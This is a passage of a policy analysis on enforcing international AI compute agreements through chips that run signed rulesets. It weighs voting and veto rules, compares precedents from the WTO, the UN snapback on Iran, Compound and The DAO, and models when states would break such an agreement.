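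If everyone contributed all ten of their tokens, each student ended the round with 20, compared with ten if nobody contributed. But a student who kept all ten while the other four contributed theirs ended with 26. Each student therefore did best by keeping their tokens while the others contributed, even though the group as a whole did best when everyone contributed.

All the groups played ten rounds without voting. Average contributions fell from about 46% of the tokens to 27%. The experimenters then changed the rules for most groups and had them play ten more rounds.

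Six groups continued as before. In the other 22, members could propose how much everyone should contribute and then vote, and a proposal needed three votes to pass. In six of these groups, the computer imposed any successful proposal on all five members. In eight, it announced the result, but members could ignore it. The last eight also had non-binding votes, but members could pay to reduce the earnings of anyone who disobeyed.

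| Rule in the last ten rounds | Number of groups | Contributions over those rounds | Extra tokens per member, compared with no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 6 | Fell from 45% to 13% | – |
| Non-binding vote | 8 | Fell to 35% within three rounds and 23% by the end | 1.1 |
| Non-binding vote with punishment | 8 | Started at about 80% and stayed around that level or higher | 5.7 |
| Binding vote | 6 | Started at about 90% and reached 100% in the last three rounds | 6.7 |

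Students in the groups with non-binding votes understood what was good for the group. They passed a proposal in 54 of 80 rounds, and 44 of those proposals were for everyone to contribute all their tokens. Under the proposals that passed, members were supposed to contribute an average of 45.8 of the group's 50 tokens, but they contributed only 21.2. Typically, more than three of the five members broke the rule their group had just adopted.

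When members could punish one another, only about one person disobeyed every two rounds on average. Taking away half of someone's earnings cost nine tokens, but groups that could punish still earned more than 80% of the maximum after paying for it, compared with about 65% for groups that had only non-binding votes.

The results support the idea that a vote may change little if members can ignore it. They also suggest that states might get much of the benefit of a self-executing vote by observing and penalising violations, as they would in a verification-based agreement. However, the students could see exactly who had disobeyed, and those they punished could not retaliate. Kroll and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Nikiforakis in which contributions fell sharply when players could retaliate. States can also retaliate, and they may have trouble proving a violation.

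The experiment is a poor guide to how governments would feel about being outvoted. All five students had the same tokens and payoffs, so each was better off if everyone obeyed a full-contribution rule than if nobody contributed. A state whose companies lead in AI might be worse off under a lower training cap even if every other state obeyed it. Kroll and colleagues recognise that members with less to gain might resist a majority's proposal, and that groups might then seek unanimous decisions.

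The students also could not choose whether to play under a binding rule, because the experimenters assigned each group its rule. The stakes were small, at six cents a token. The experiment can therefore show that binding votes solve a problem of trust among people with the same interests, but not that governments with conflicting interests would accept them.

### A state that expects to lose

Suppose one of the five states in the earlier example favours measures only 20% of the time, while the others still favour them 60% of the time. That state might have the most advanced AI industry, so most new restrictions would burden it the most. The gains and losses from each measure are the same as before.

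| Arrangement | Fifth state's average gain per vote | Average gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing vote, three of five | −0.070 | 0.163 |
| Unanimity | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Three of five, with a veto for the fifth state only | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| The other four go ahead alone, three of four | 0 | 0.160, if the measures work without the fifth |

The fifth state would lose by joining under the majority rule, because it would often have to carry out measures it opposed. If nothing else mattered, it would join only with a veto, whether it alone had one or every state did.

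A state can also have this problem if it usually agrees with the others but has much more to lose when it disagrees. Suppose the fifth state favours measures 60% of the time, like everyone else, but loses more than about 1.3 whenever the others outvote it. It would be better off staying out of a self-executing majority system, even though it would be on the winning side of most votes.

Whether the others would grant the veto depends on how much they need the fifth state. If their measures work without it, they would do much better by going ahead alone than by giving it a veto. If the measures fail without it, even 0.035 is better than nothing. A state that designs essential chips or owns a large share of the world's computing power could therefore demand a veto that an equally reluctant small state would not get.

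The others might instead pay the fifth state to accept the majority rule. A payment of 0.070 per vote would cover its expected loss and cost each of the other four less than 0.02, leaving them far better off than if they gave it a veto. Maggi and Morelli warn that if states were compensated only when they voted against a measure that passed, supporters might pretend to object. A fixed payment avoids this, but the chips would not enforce it, and a government might think no plausible sum makes up for losing its lead in AI.

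### Why great powers would still want vetoes

Aarne and Petrie predict that major states would insist on blocking power because a majority might otherwise target the chips or models that one state relies on, either over a political dispute or to force it to share its technology.

This is compatible with Maggi and Morelli's case for majority voting, because the two arguments concern different decisions. Maggi and Morelli look for the rule that would best serve a typical member when no one yet knows who will lose which votes. Aarne and Petrie consider what a particular state would accept when it already has some idea of its interests. Guaranteed enforcement makes majority decisions workable once states have joined, but joining is still not worthwhile for a state that expects to lose too often.

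Self-execution may even make joining less attractive to the fifth state. Under an ordinary treaty with a majority rule, that state could join, carry out the measures it liked and ignore the rest. If measures failed without its participation and the other states tolerated its refusals, it would have an informal veto, and its average gain would be 0.082, the same as with a formal veto. Self-execution would remove the informal veto, so the state would have more reason to demand a formal one.

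Aarne and Petrie also describe when a major state might do without a veto. Some governments may want a supermajority to be able to restrain a state that becomes too powerful, and they could agree to this if they were uncertain enough about which state it would be. Maggi and Morelli's model starts from a similar assumption, that nobody knows which side of future votes they will be on. But countries with leading AI companies already know that new training limits would probably target them, while countries with little AI industry have less reason to expect this.

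Political power can justify vetoes even when every state wants to join. Maggi and Morelli note that some states would lose relatively little if an organisation broke up, so the threat of ending cooperation is less effective at making them comply. They suggest, without fully modelling it, that the best arrangement may sometimes give vetoes only to these states. This argument would be much weaker if chips guaranteed compliance, at least while a powerful state could not easily replace the chips.

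Caro-Burnett offers another explanation, using a model based on the United Nations Security Council, where five permanent members each have a veto and ten other seats rotate among the remaining UN members. In one version of the model, the founders design the organisation purely for their own benefit. Giving each founder a veto is then best for them, even with perfect enforcement, if an unwanted measure would harm one founder more than it would benefit all the others combined. With five founders, four of whom gain equally, the fifth's loss would have to be more than four times one supporter's gain, as in the extreme case above.

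Caro-Burnett assumes that every member gains on average even if it has no say, which would explain why countries belong to the United Nations without ever sitting on the Security Council. The fifth state does not meet this assumption. If it took part in every measure, it would lose 0.22 on average, because it would gain 0.5 a fifth of the time and lose 0.4 the rest of the time. A country that mainly imports AI might meet the assumption, because it could benefit from safety rules that place little burden on it. The likely result would be a few states with vetoes and many others with limited influence, roughly as Aarne and Petrie describe. They propose that smaller states form a bloc that shares one veto, so that they also have a reason to cooperate.

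States that pay for an organisation may object when others control it. O'Neill and Peleg (2000), in *Reconciling Power and Equality*, describe how the US Congress voted in 1985 to cut the American contribution to the United Nations by a fifth unless votes on the budget were weighted. A large contributor with no veto could pressure the others by withholding money. If contributions had been collected automatically, the United States would have had more reason to insist on greater voting power before joining.

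Weighted votes can give a state a veto even if the agreement includes no explicit veto. If the fifth state had two votes and the other four had one each, and an update needed five of the six votes to pass, the fifth state could block any update alone. Any other state would need a second state to block one.

Vetoes have considerable drawbacks. In the example with the reluctant fifth state, about 54% of measures would pass under the three-vote rule, but only 16% would if that state had a veto. Aarne and Petrie point out that the approver most willing to take risks with AI would effectively set the level of caution for everyone. Adding more approvers would tend to worsen this problem and slow agreement on new rules. Any approver could also threaten to withhold its signature for unrelated reasons.

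States could reduce this problem by distinguishing strong opposition from mild disagreement. In laboratory experiments described in a World Economic Forum article (2015), Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe compared ordinary unanimity with a version that allowed "constructive abstention", in which members can decline to support a measure without blocking it. The results strongly favoured the version with abstention. On AI chips, a missing signature looks the same whether a state objects or merely has doubts. Designers would need to let an approver sign a separate statement that it does not object, and have the chips count this towards unanimity.

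Another way to protect states that have no veto is to let them leave. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that 41% of organisations with unanimous voting have exit clauses. The share is 57% where each state has one vote and the majority decides, and 77% where votes are weighted, usually in favour of powerful states. This suggests that a right to leave can partly substitute for a veto. It would be a weaker substitute in a ruleset-based agreement, because a state that left would still depend on chips whose rules the other members controlled until it could replace those chips.

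## What happened when other collective decisions were made automatic?

Governments and online communities have tried before to make collective decisions that opponents could not stop. World trade rulings in 1995 and United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2025 became automatic in law, although governments still had to carry them out. In two blockchain cases, from 2016 and 2021, code carried out the decision itself, as a signed ruleset would. In all four cases, people who disliked the outcome looked for another way to delay, dispute or reverse it.

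### World trade rulings

For most of the GATT's history, a government that lost a trade dispute could veto the ruling. A panel of independent experts heard the case and wrote a report, which became binding only if every member, including the loser, agreed to adopt it. Governments used this veto less than one might expect. The trade lawyer Robert Hudec, in *Enforcing International Trade Law* (1993), examined 207 complaints made up to 1989 and found that nearly nine in ten valid ones at least partly satisfied the complaining state.

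The record worsened in the 1980s as the disputes became harder. In 1987 the United States complained about a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Community blocked a US attempt to put the scientific question to a group of experts. In 1989 the United States retaliated on its own authority with 100% tariffs on roughly $100 million of European goods.

The WTO, which replaced the GATT in January 1995, reversed the rule. A panel's report now becomes binding unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The US trade representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) calls this "negative consensus" and mentions that either side can appeal before the members adopt the report, an exception that later became very important. Negative consensus also applies to setting up a panel, adopting an appeal ruling and authorising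 retaliation.

Losing governments therefore gave up their veto, but they gained the right to appeal. The WTO created a seven-member Appellate Body, partly because governments that could no longer block a bad panel report wanted a way to correct it. Many governments accepted the new system because they hoped it would stop the United States from punishing trading partners unilaterally under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974.

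Governments then began almost 600 disputes in the WTO's first 25 years, about 24 a year, compared with about five a year in Hudec's count. Automatic rulings do not explain the whole increase, because the WTO had more members and its rules also covered services and intellectual property. Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt, in *Developing Countries and GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2003), found that rich complainants won full concessions more often than they had under the GATT, while poor complainants gained much less.

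The WTO cannot change a country's laws, so a losing government can still decide whether to comply. If it does not, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate with tariffs. The beef dispute returned under the new rules, and in 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the European ban, but Europe kept it. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year. The two sides did not settle until 2009, when Europe agreed to admit more American beef from untreated cattle.

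The United States also paid to avoid complying with a ruling against its cotton subsidies. After Brazil won the right to retaliate, the United States began paying $147.3 million a year in 2010 into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, while keeping most of the subsidies. Automatic rulings had made noncompliance more visible and more expensive, but a rich government could still afford it.

### The Appellate Body runs out of members

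The WTO's automatic procedure depended on appointments to its Appellate Body, which were not automatic and require every government's agreement. Members serve four-year terms, and three of them must hear each appeal. According to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*, the United States has prevented new appointments since 2017. In December 2019, the terms of two of the last three members ended, which left too few to hear an appeal.

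A WTO panel report does not bind a government while its appeal is pending. Since December 2019, there has been no one to hear appeals, so a losing government can appeal and leave the ruling without legal force for as long as the seats stay empty. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". It restores most of the veto that losing governments had until 1995. *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), treats 11 December 2019 as the date when the WTO stopped guaranteeing a binding resolution of disputes.

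At a November 2026 meeting, the United States again objected that the Appellate Body went beyond applying the rules and created rights and obligations that members never negotiated. It referred to 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 that it had presented the month before. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), a summary of the meeting, reports that Colombia, speaking for 132 members, had just proposed filling the body's seats for the 102nd time, and that the United States again refused.

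The United States has also made use of the vacancies. In February 2026, it blocked the 95th such proposal and at the same time appealed a panel ruling against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

Brazil may face the same tactic. In 2026 the United States used Section 301 to impose additional duties of 25% and 12.5% on Brazilian goods, and in November Brazil asked for a panel. The United States objected, but a first objection only delays the panel, because the WTO sets it up at the second request unless every member opposes it. If the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can still appeal, and the ruling will then wait for judges whom the United States refuses to appoint.

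In 2020, other governments created a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members agree to send appeals to arbitrators. The first award under it came in December 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement does not bind it.

WTO members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would remove both the loophole and the right of appeal. They have not agreed on a remedy. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that a two-day General Council meeting produced no concrete decisions on proposed reforms.

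Governments now use the system much less. The case about Brazilian goods is number 646, so they have brought about 50 disputes since the end of 2019, or fewer than eight a year. Some of the decline predates the paralysis, and governments may have other reasons for avoiding litigation, but a complainant has less reason to spend years on a case if the loser can block the ruling.

A training cap on AI chips would depend less on judges, because the guarantee processor could apply the cap without a hearing. But the agreement would still need inspectors and adjudicators, and if every state had to consent to their appointment, one state could keep the posts empty. Unlike a WTO ruling under appeal, the cap would stay in force on existing chips, but other states would gradually become less sure that new chips were sound.

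The American complaint that judges wrote new rules could also recur. A government that thought the programmers had gone beyond the text of a decision might well refuse to approve their successors.

### The UN snapback on Iran

Under a deal reached in 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore included a "snapback" procedure. Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran had seriously broken it. After 30 days, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

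A permanent member of the Security Council normally uses its veto to stop sanctions, but under snapback it could veto the continuation of sanctions relief and so bring the sanctions back. Russia and China could not prevent this on their own, which is why CBS News described the procedure as veto-proof.

The first attempt to use snapback failed. President Trump had taken the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, but in August 2020 his administration tried to trigger snapback, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the claim. The administration announced in September that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government acted as if they had not, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

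France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the procedure again in August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

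A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* shows that the proposal failed by the same margin, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. The UN Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, regards the sanctions as back in force from 27 September 2025 and has restored the list of people and companies they cover.

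Russia and China say that the procedure never validly began. Before the first vote, Russia called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal and said they had no grounds to use snapback. The United Kingdom replied that the text required only a notification from a participant. Russia and China hold that the remaining restrictions ended on 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was originally due to expire, and that the Council has no further reason to deal with Iran's nuclear programme.

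The table shows which steps snapback made automatic and which still needed somebody's agreement.

| Step | What it takes | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the six old resolutions | Nothing, unless the Council votes to continue relief | In force, according to the Secretariat and most Council members |
| Put the sanctions into national law | Action by each government | The EU and UK have done so, but Russia rejects the sanctions |
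| Choose a chair for the sanctions committee | Agreement among all 15 Council members | No chair as of September |
| Appoint experts to investigate violations | Consensus | Nobody appointed |
| Renew the experts' mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed by Russia and China |

### What governments did after the snapback

The restored resolutions bind every UN member, but they do not enforce themselves. Governments had to put the measures back into their own laws, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN-mandated sanctions against Iran and additional EU and UK sanctions* (2025), a law firm's guide. The EU did this almost at once. Debevoise's *United Nations, European Union and United Kingdom Reimposed Sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports that the EU adopted a regulation on 29 September 2025 that revived all the sanctions it had lifted in 2016. The regulation went beyond the UN measures and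 also restricted transfers of money and imports of Iranian oil.

Russia said that it would not enforce the sanctions, according to SBS. China's position mattered more economically because it buys a lot of Iranian oil, and Al-Monitor (2025) reported that European governments did not know how China would react. In remarks published by VOA, the United States has since accused Russia of breaking the restored resolutions by repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. These are accusations by a rival, and the UN experts who would normally have investigated them were never appointed.

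Those experts should have returned when the sanctions did. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, noted in September 2025 that some analysts expected Russia and China to contest both the committee and its experts. The two governments did so and, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), apparently rejected the Secretariat's candidates in April and opposed an American request to update the sanctions list.

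They also fought over procedure. In March 2026, the United States held the Council's presidency and wanted to include a briefing by the sanctions committee in the month's schedule. Russia and China blocked the whole schedule. The United States convened the briefing anyway, and Russia forced a vote on whether it could go ahead. Eleven members voted in favour and only Russia and China voted against, which was not enough to stop the briefing because no veto applies to procedural questions. Western governments could therefore hold meetings about the committee, but they still could not get it to function.

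The dispute spread to subjects unrelated to Iran. By August 2026, the Council had gone eight months without agreeing on leaders for any of its committees, the longest such delay in its history. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group sees this as Russian retaliation for the snapback, with implicit Chinese support (quoted in Massoud, 2026, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Other governments took turns as caretakers so that urgent business could continue.

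The experts' mandate came up for renewal in September because, unlike the committee's, it had a fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). Russia and China vetoed the renewal on 17 September, nine days before the mandate was due to expire. Eleven members voted to keep it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Snapback had reversed the veto for only one decision, so the renewal followed the ordinary rule.

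The United States then gave up on the panel. It said it would focus on finding the committee a chair and updating the list, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Liberia had suggested in June that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

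Massoud (2026) reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to do the monitoring. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set a precedent when they formed their own monitoring team outside the Council after Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on North Korea in 2024.

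The disagreement also gives governments with no strong view a reason to do little. The British ambassador insisted at a Council meeting in September that member states must apply the sanctions without exception, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). But a trading country that would rather not inspect Iranian cargo can now point to two permanent members who say that no such duty exists. In the EU's refugee dispute, governments at least accepted that the court could decide what the law required, whereas no court has settled the status of the snapback.

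### How far the snapback resembles a vote on chips

Snapback was automatic only in law, so its effect still depended on governments complying. If the sanctions had worked like a ruleset adopted by a self-executing vote, the alleged arms shipments between Russia and Iran would have become impossible on 27 September 2025, whatever Russia thought of the procedure. A signed ruleset would still work on chips that had already loaded it, even if Russia refused to recognise it.

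Even if the chips enforced an update automatically, a government that considered it invalid could still turn away inspectors, refuse to sign later updates or obstruct the same states in other organisations, as Russia did in the Council. Automatic enforcement might provoke more of this retaliation if states had fewer other ways to object.

In 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure after leaving the deal, claiming that it still could because the resolution named it. The attempt failed because the other governments ignored the claim. A chip would instead check whether the American key was still on the list of authorised signers. If nobody had removed the key, the signature would count, even if thirteen of fifteen governments thought it should not. States would therefore have to decide in advance when a departing member loses its key and who can remove it.

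### Compound's faulty update

Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain. People deposit digital money to earn interest, and others borrow it. The service rewards both groups with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the code. If enough of them approve a change, the blockchain installs it without a further decision by anyone, including the company that built Compound.

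In September 2021, token holders approved Proposal 62, which changed how Compound divided rewards between lenders and borrowers. It took effect on 29 September. The new code mistakenly used a "greater than" sign where it needed "greater than or equal to", so some users could claim far more COMP than they had earned. The contract that paid the rewards held about 280,000 COMP, then worth between $80 million and $90 million, and users began to collect it within hours.

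Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, announced that nobody could switch the rewards off. A small group called the "pause guardian" could suspend certain functions in an emergency, including new loans, but not the distribution of COMP. Any repair had to go through the normal process, which took about seven days: two for review, three for voting and two more before the approved code could take effect.

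The waiting period made the loss worse. Most of the undistributed COMP sat in a second contract, the reservoir, which made a fixed amount available for every new block of transactions. Those tokens moved to the faulty contract only when somebody ran a function called "drip", which any Ethereum user could do. On 3 October somebody ran it for the first time in about two months, and about 202,000 more COMP moved into the faulty contract.

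That raised the total at risk to about 490,000 COMP, worth roughly $160 million. About two-fifths of it had reached the faulty contract while everyone waited for a repair. The repair, Proposal 64, took effect around 9 October.

Compound's supporters could do little in the meantime except ask for the money back. Leshner offered users a tenth of what they returned as a reward. He threatened to report any unreturned money to the US tax authorities as income, and suggested that he could identify most of the recipients. He apologised for the threat after an angry response. By 3 October, users had returned about 117,000 COMP, though nothing in the code required them to.

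The designers included the delay so that users could examine an approved change and withdraw their money before it took effect. Proposal 62 had gone through the same seven-day delay, when anyone could read its code, but nobody caught the error in time. The designers had not provided a faster way to deal with bad code that got through.

Of the four cases, Compound is technically the closest to a self-executing vote on chips. Keyholders approved a file, devices they did not control installed it, and the result followed whether or not anyone still wanted it. But almost everybody involved in Compound wanted the fault repaired, and the problem was how quickly they could do it. Governments might also disagree about whether an update was faulty. A state that had voted for a higher training cap might delay correcting an error that allowed larger runs.

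Chips would also make some repairs harder. Rollback protection would prevent operators from reinstalling the previous version after a bad update, so the approvers would have to sign the old rules again as a new version and get operators to load it. Operators would do so quickly if the fault had stopped their work, but if the fault had loosened a limit, they might wait for the faulty ruleset to expire. If the fault prevented chips from accepting any later update, new signatures would not help, and engineers might have to replace the hardware.

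States also could not undo everything that happened before the repair. Compound's users could return tokens, but a developer that had trained a model above the cap during a fault would still have the model, and the ruleset could at most restrict how the developer's chips used it.

### The DAO and the split in Ethereum

In The DAO, an investment fund launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016, participants rejected an outcome that the code had allowed and changed the blockchain to reverse it. The fund had no managers, so investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2017 that the fund had raised about 12 million ether, worth about $150 million in 2016. Under the fund's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

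The fund's designers worried that a majority could vote to pay itself the minority's money, so they let dissenters split off and take their share of the ether into a new "child" fund. The code that carried out these splits was flawed because it sent the ether before updating the investor's balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker used a program that repeated the request to split before the first one had finished, so the fund kept paying out against the same balance. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the total, into a child fund.

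Every payment followed the code. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the ether was therefore a legitimate reward. An ordinary fund's managers or bank would have had discretion to step in, but the investors had given that up, and nobody could simply freeze the account.

This time, a waiting period gave Ethereum's developers time to consider a response, because the child fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. The developers first proposed that the computers maintaining the blockchain refuse to process transactions involving the stolen money. This required only a modest change, but researchers found in late June that it would expose the network to a flood of nearly free junk transactions, and the developers dropped it.

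They then proposed a "hard fork", a change to the rules that makes new software incompatible with the old. The fork would move the ether from The DAO and its child funds into a new contract from which investors could claim refunds. In an informal online poll, about 87% of the vote, weighted by ether held, was in favour, though the holders of most ether did not vote. The change took effect on 20 July 2016, 33 days after the attack.

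The fork left the record of the attacker's transactions in place, although people often say that it rewrote Ethereum's history. It changed who held the money, which no valid transaction could have done. Supporters thought the theft was large enough to justify an exception. Opponents replied that a blockchain was worthless if its users would overturn any result that enough of them disliked, and that they had joined on the understanding that this would not happen.

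Nobody could force those opponents to install the new software. Some kept running the old version, so the majority reversed the outcome only on its own chain, and the attacker kept the ether on the old one. Exchanges soon began to trade the old chain's currency separately, and the chain survived under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had held ether before the split now held both currencies.

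Ethereum's rules had force because thousands of people chose to run the same software on computers they controlled, and those people could choose different software. A chip with a guarantee processor would deny its owner that choice. If most approvers regretted an outcome, they could sign a new ruleset, as Ethereum's majority adopted new software. But a minority that preferred the old rules could not keep using them after they expired.

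### Where discretion reappeared

The four systems removed discretion at one point, and people recovered it at others.

| Case | Who lost discretion | Where it reappeared | How long this took |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, 1995 | Governments that lost a dispute | Appointments to the Appellate Body | About 22 years until the United States blocked all appointments |
| Iran snapback, 2025 | Permanent members opposed to sanctions | Recognition of the decision and the staffing of its monitors | No time, because Russia and China rejected the result at once |
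| Compound, 2021 | The company and users who wanted to stop the payments | Voluntary returns and a new vote, because the emergency powers did not cover rewards | About ten days until the repair |
| The DAO, 2016 | Investors who wanted the theft reversed | Replacement of the software by most users, and refusal by a minority | 33 days until the fork |

These cases probably exaggerate how often automatic decisions fail, because they are famous for going wrong. The WTO's appeals worked for more than two decades, and Compound's users had installed many earlier updates without a comparable accident. The cases are more useful for showing where resistance is likely to appear than for estimating how likely it is.

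Blocking appointments is the most plausible way for a state to weaken a chip agreement without leaving it. A government could agree to every update and still reject each candidate to run the inspectorate, giving some reason each time. This resembles quiet noncompliance, but it affects all members instead of only the state that objects. By blocking appointments at the WTO, the United States has made the organization's rulings less reliable for everybody, including American exporters.

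Refusing to recognise a decision would work less well against chips than it did against the snapback. Russia could ignore the sanctions and keep trading with Iran. A state that ignored a ruleset would face lockdown within months, so it would do better to contest the decision before then. Disputes over whether a vote was valid would probably be short and intense, whereas the argument over Iran has lasted more than a year.

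Compound had too little discretion when its users most needed it. But a group with emergency power to suspend any rule immediately could also use it to help a government that had just lost a vote. Almost everyone could see that Compound's payments were a mistake. States would have more trouble agreeing on whether a sudden halt to a country's training runs was a fault in the code or the intended effect of the decision.

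In the international cases, a country's power determined whether it could use these routes. The United States has held out against 132 WTO members, and Russia and China relied on vetoes that most countries do not have. In principle any WTO member can block an appointment, but a small country that did so for nine years would face pressure that the United States can ignore. With chips, states that had designers, factories or indispensable signatures could probably reopen a decision they had lost, while a country that only bought chips might have no comparable way to do so.

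Replacing the system would be the hardest option. The Ethereum minority only had to keep running free software, but a state that wanted to keep its old training cap would need a new supply of chips.

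## Is automatic enforcement more stable than verification alone?

Automatic enforcement would probably be less stable than verification alone, according to Aarne and Petrie, who modelled both. Under verification alone, rivals can drop the agreement's limits as soon as they detect a breach, which leaves the state that committed it with little advantage. Rules enforced by the chips would stop states from leaving overnight, but a state that secretly escaped them would be competing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. This conclusion looks weaker for an agreement that lasts many years, because growing stocks of chips would leave rivals less time to respond to a breach.

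### When it pays to break an agreement

The model has two major states or blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the limits or secretly break them. While both keep them, the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one breaks them, the other eventually finds out and abandons them too, and the two race for dominance. Winning the race is worth U(W), and losing it is worth 0. A catastrophe that ruins both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI systems, is also worth 0.

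P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If it does not, P(W|D) is the chance that the winner is the first state to defect, meaning the first to break the limits. Neither state gains by defecting if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W), the value a state places on winning. A state that wanted as much territory and wealth as possible might value winning at 2 to 10, and one that mainly wanted to keep what it had might value it at little more than 1. Aarne and Petrie put P(doom) at 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie expect an uncoordinated race to be more dangerous than that.

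With these values, P(W|D) must stay below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. A state would defect only if moving first gave it roughly three-to-one odds of winning. The table shows how this limit changes with the other two numbers.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit if P(doom) is 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 88% | 93% | None | None |
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | 95% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 71% |
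| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 48% |

If winning is worth 3, a state would defect even if moving first gave it no advantage. "None" means that even a state certain to beat its rival would keep the agreement. This happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is a third when winning is worth 1.5. The paper gives this threshold as 1/U(W), but that does not follow from its inequality. Aarne and Petrie admit that the result is unrealistic, because a state with a commanding lead could slow down and make its own development safer.

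### Joining and staying

A state deciding whether to join can apply the same test, using its chance of winning without an agreement. A leader with an 80% chance joins only if 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − P(doom)) is below 1, which means it must think the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%. If it thinks the risk is 10%, it expects 1.08 from racing and stays out. Its rival expects only 0.27 from racing, so it could offer the leader concessions worth a little more than 0.08 and still do better than by racing. If winning is worth 2, the leader joins without concessions only if it thinks the risk is above 37.5%.

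Some states would want to join an agreement and then be tempted to break it. Suppose two equal states each value winning at 2 and put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. A race without an agreement is worth 0.9 to each, so both prefer to join. But if defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, defecting is worth 1.08, which is more than keeping the agreement is worth. Verification alone would then fail. A ruleset could help these two states a great deal, as long as neither found a way to escape it.

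### Sudden collapse and one-sided escape

Under a verification-based agreement, every state can still use its chips to break the limits. If one state exceeds a training cap, the other can start an equally large run as soon as it finds out, so P(W|D) stays fairly close to 50%. However, the agreement could collapse very suddenly. Both states would have large stocks of chips ready for methods that the agreement had prohibited, and little time to check whether those methods were safe. In the model, this extra danger raises P(doom) and so makes states less willing to defect, but it would also make any collapse worse.

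Arms treaties often try to slow withdrawal by requiring notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that START allowed a party to withdraw over "extraordinary events" with six months' notice. A verification-based agreement on AI could include the same clause, but a government in a hurry could ignore it. Leaving a ruleset that chips enforce would be slow whatever the government wanted, because it would first have to replace its chips. Petrie and colleagues think this would help smaller states trust powerful states' promises about their future use of AI.

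A ruleset is most dangerous when it fails for only one state. That state's rivals might discover the breach quickly and still be unable to respond, because their own chips would continue to apply the cap. If every approver had to sign a new ruleset, the state that had escaped the cap could keep its rivals restricted by withholding its signature. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four could sign a release without it, but if two rival blocs each held a veto, the restricted bloc could not release itself.

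A hypothetical example shows why Aarne and Petrie prefer verification. Suppose winning is worth 1.5. Under verification, the first defector has a 55% chance of winning, and the sudden race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, so defecting is worth 0.66. Under a ruleset, a state that has escaped the ruleset has an 85% chance of winning, and the slower race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Defecting is then worth 1.15, so the state defects.

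That comparison assumes the state has already found a way to escape. Under verification, any state can break the limits and refrains only because it expects to lose by doing so, whereas under a ruleset most states could not break them on a large scale even if they wanted to. If there were a one in ten chance that some state would find a way to escape the ruleset on large numbers of chips, the ruleset would still hold nine times in ten, even among governments eager to race. It would fail less often than an agreement that governments were tempted to break, but a failure could leave one state far ahead of the rest.

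### If a short breach is enough

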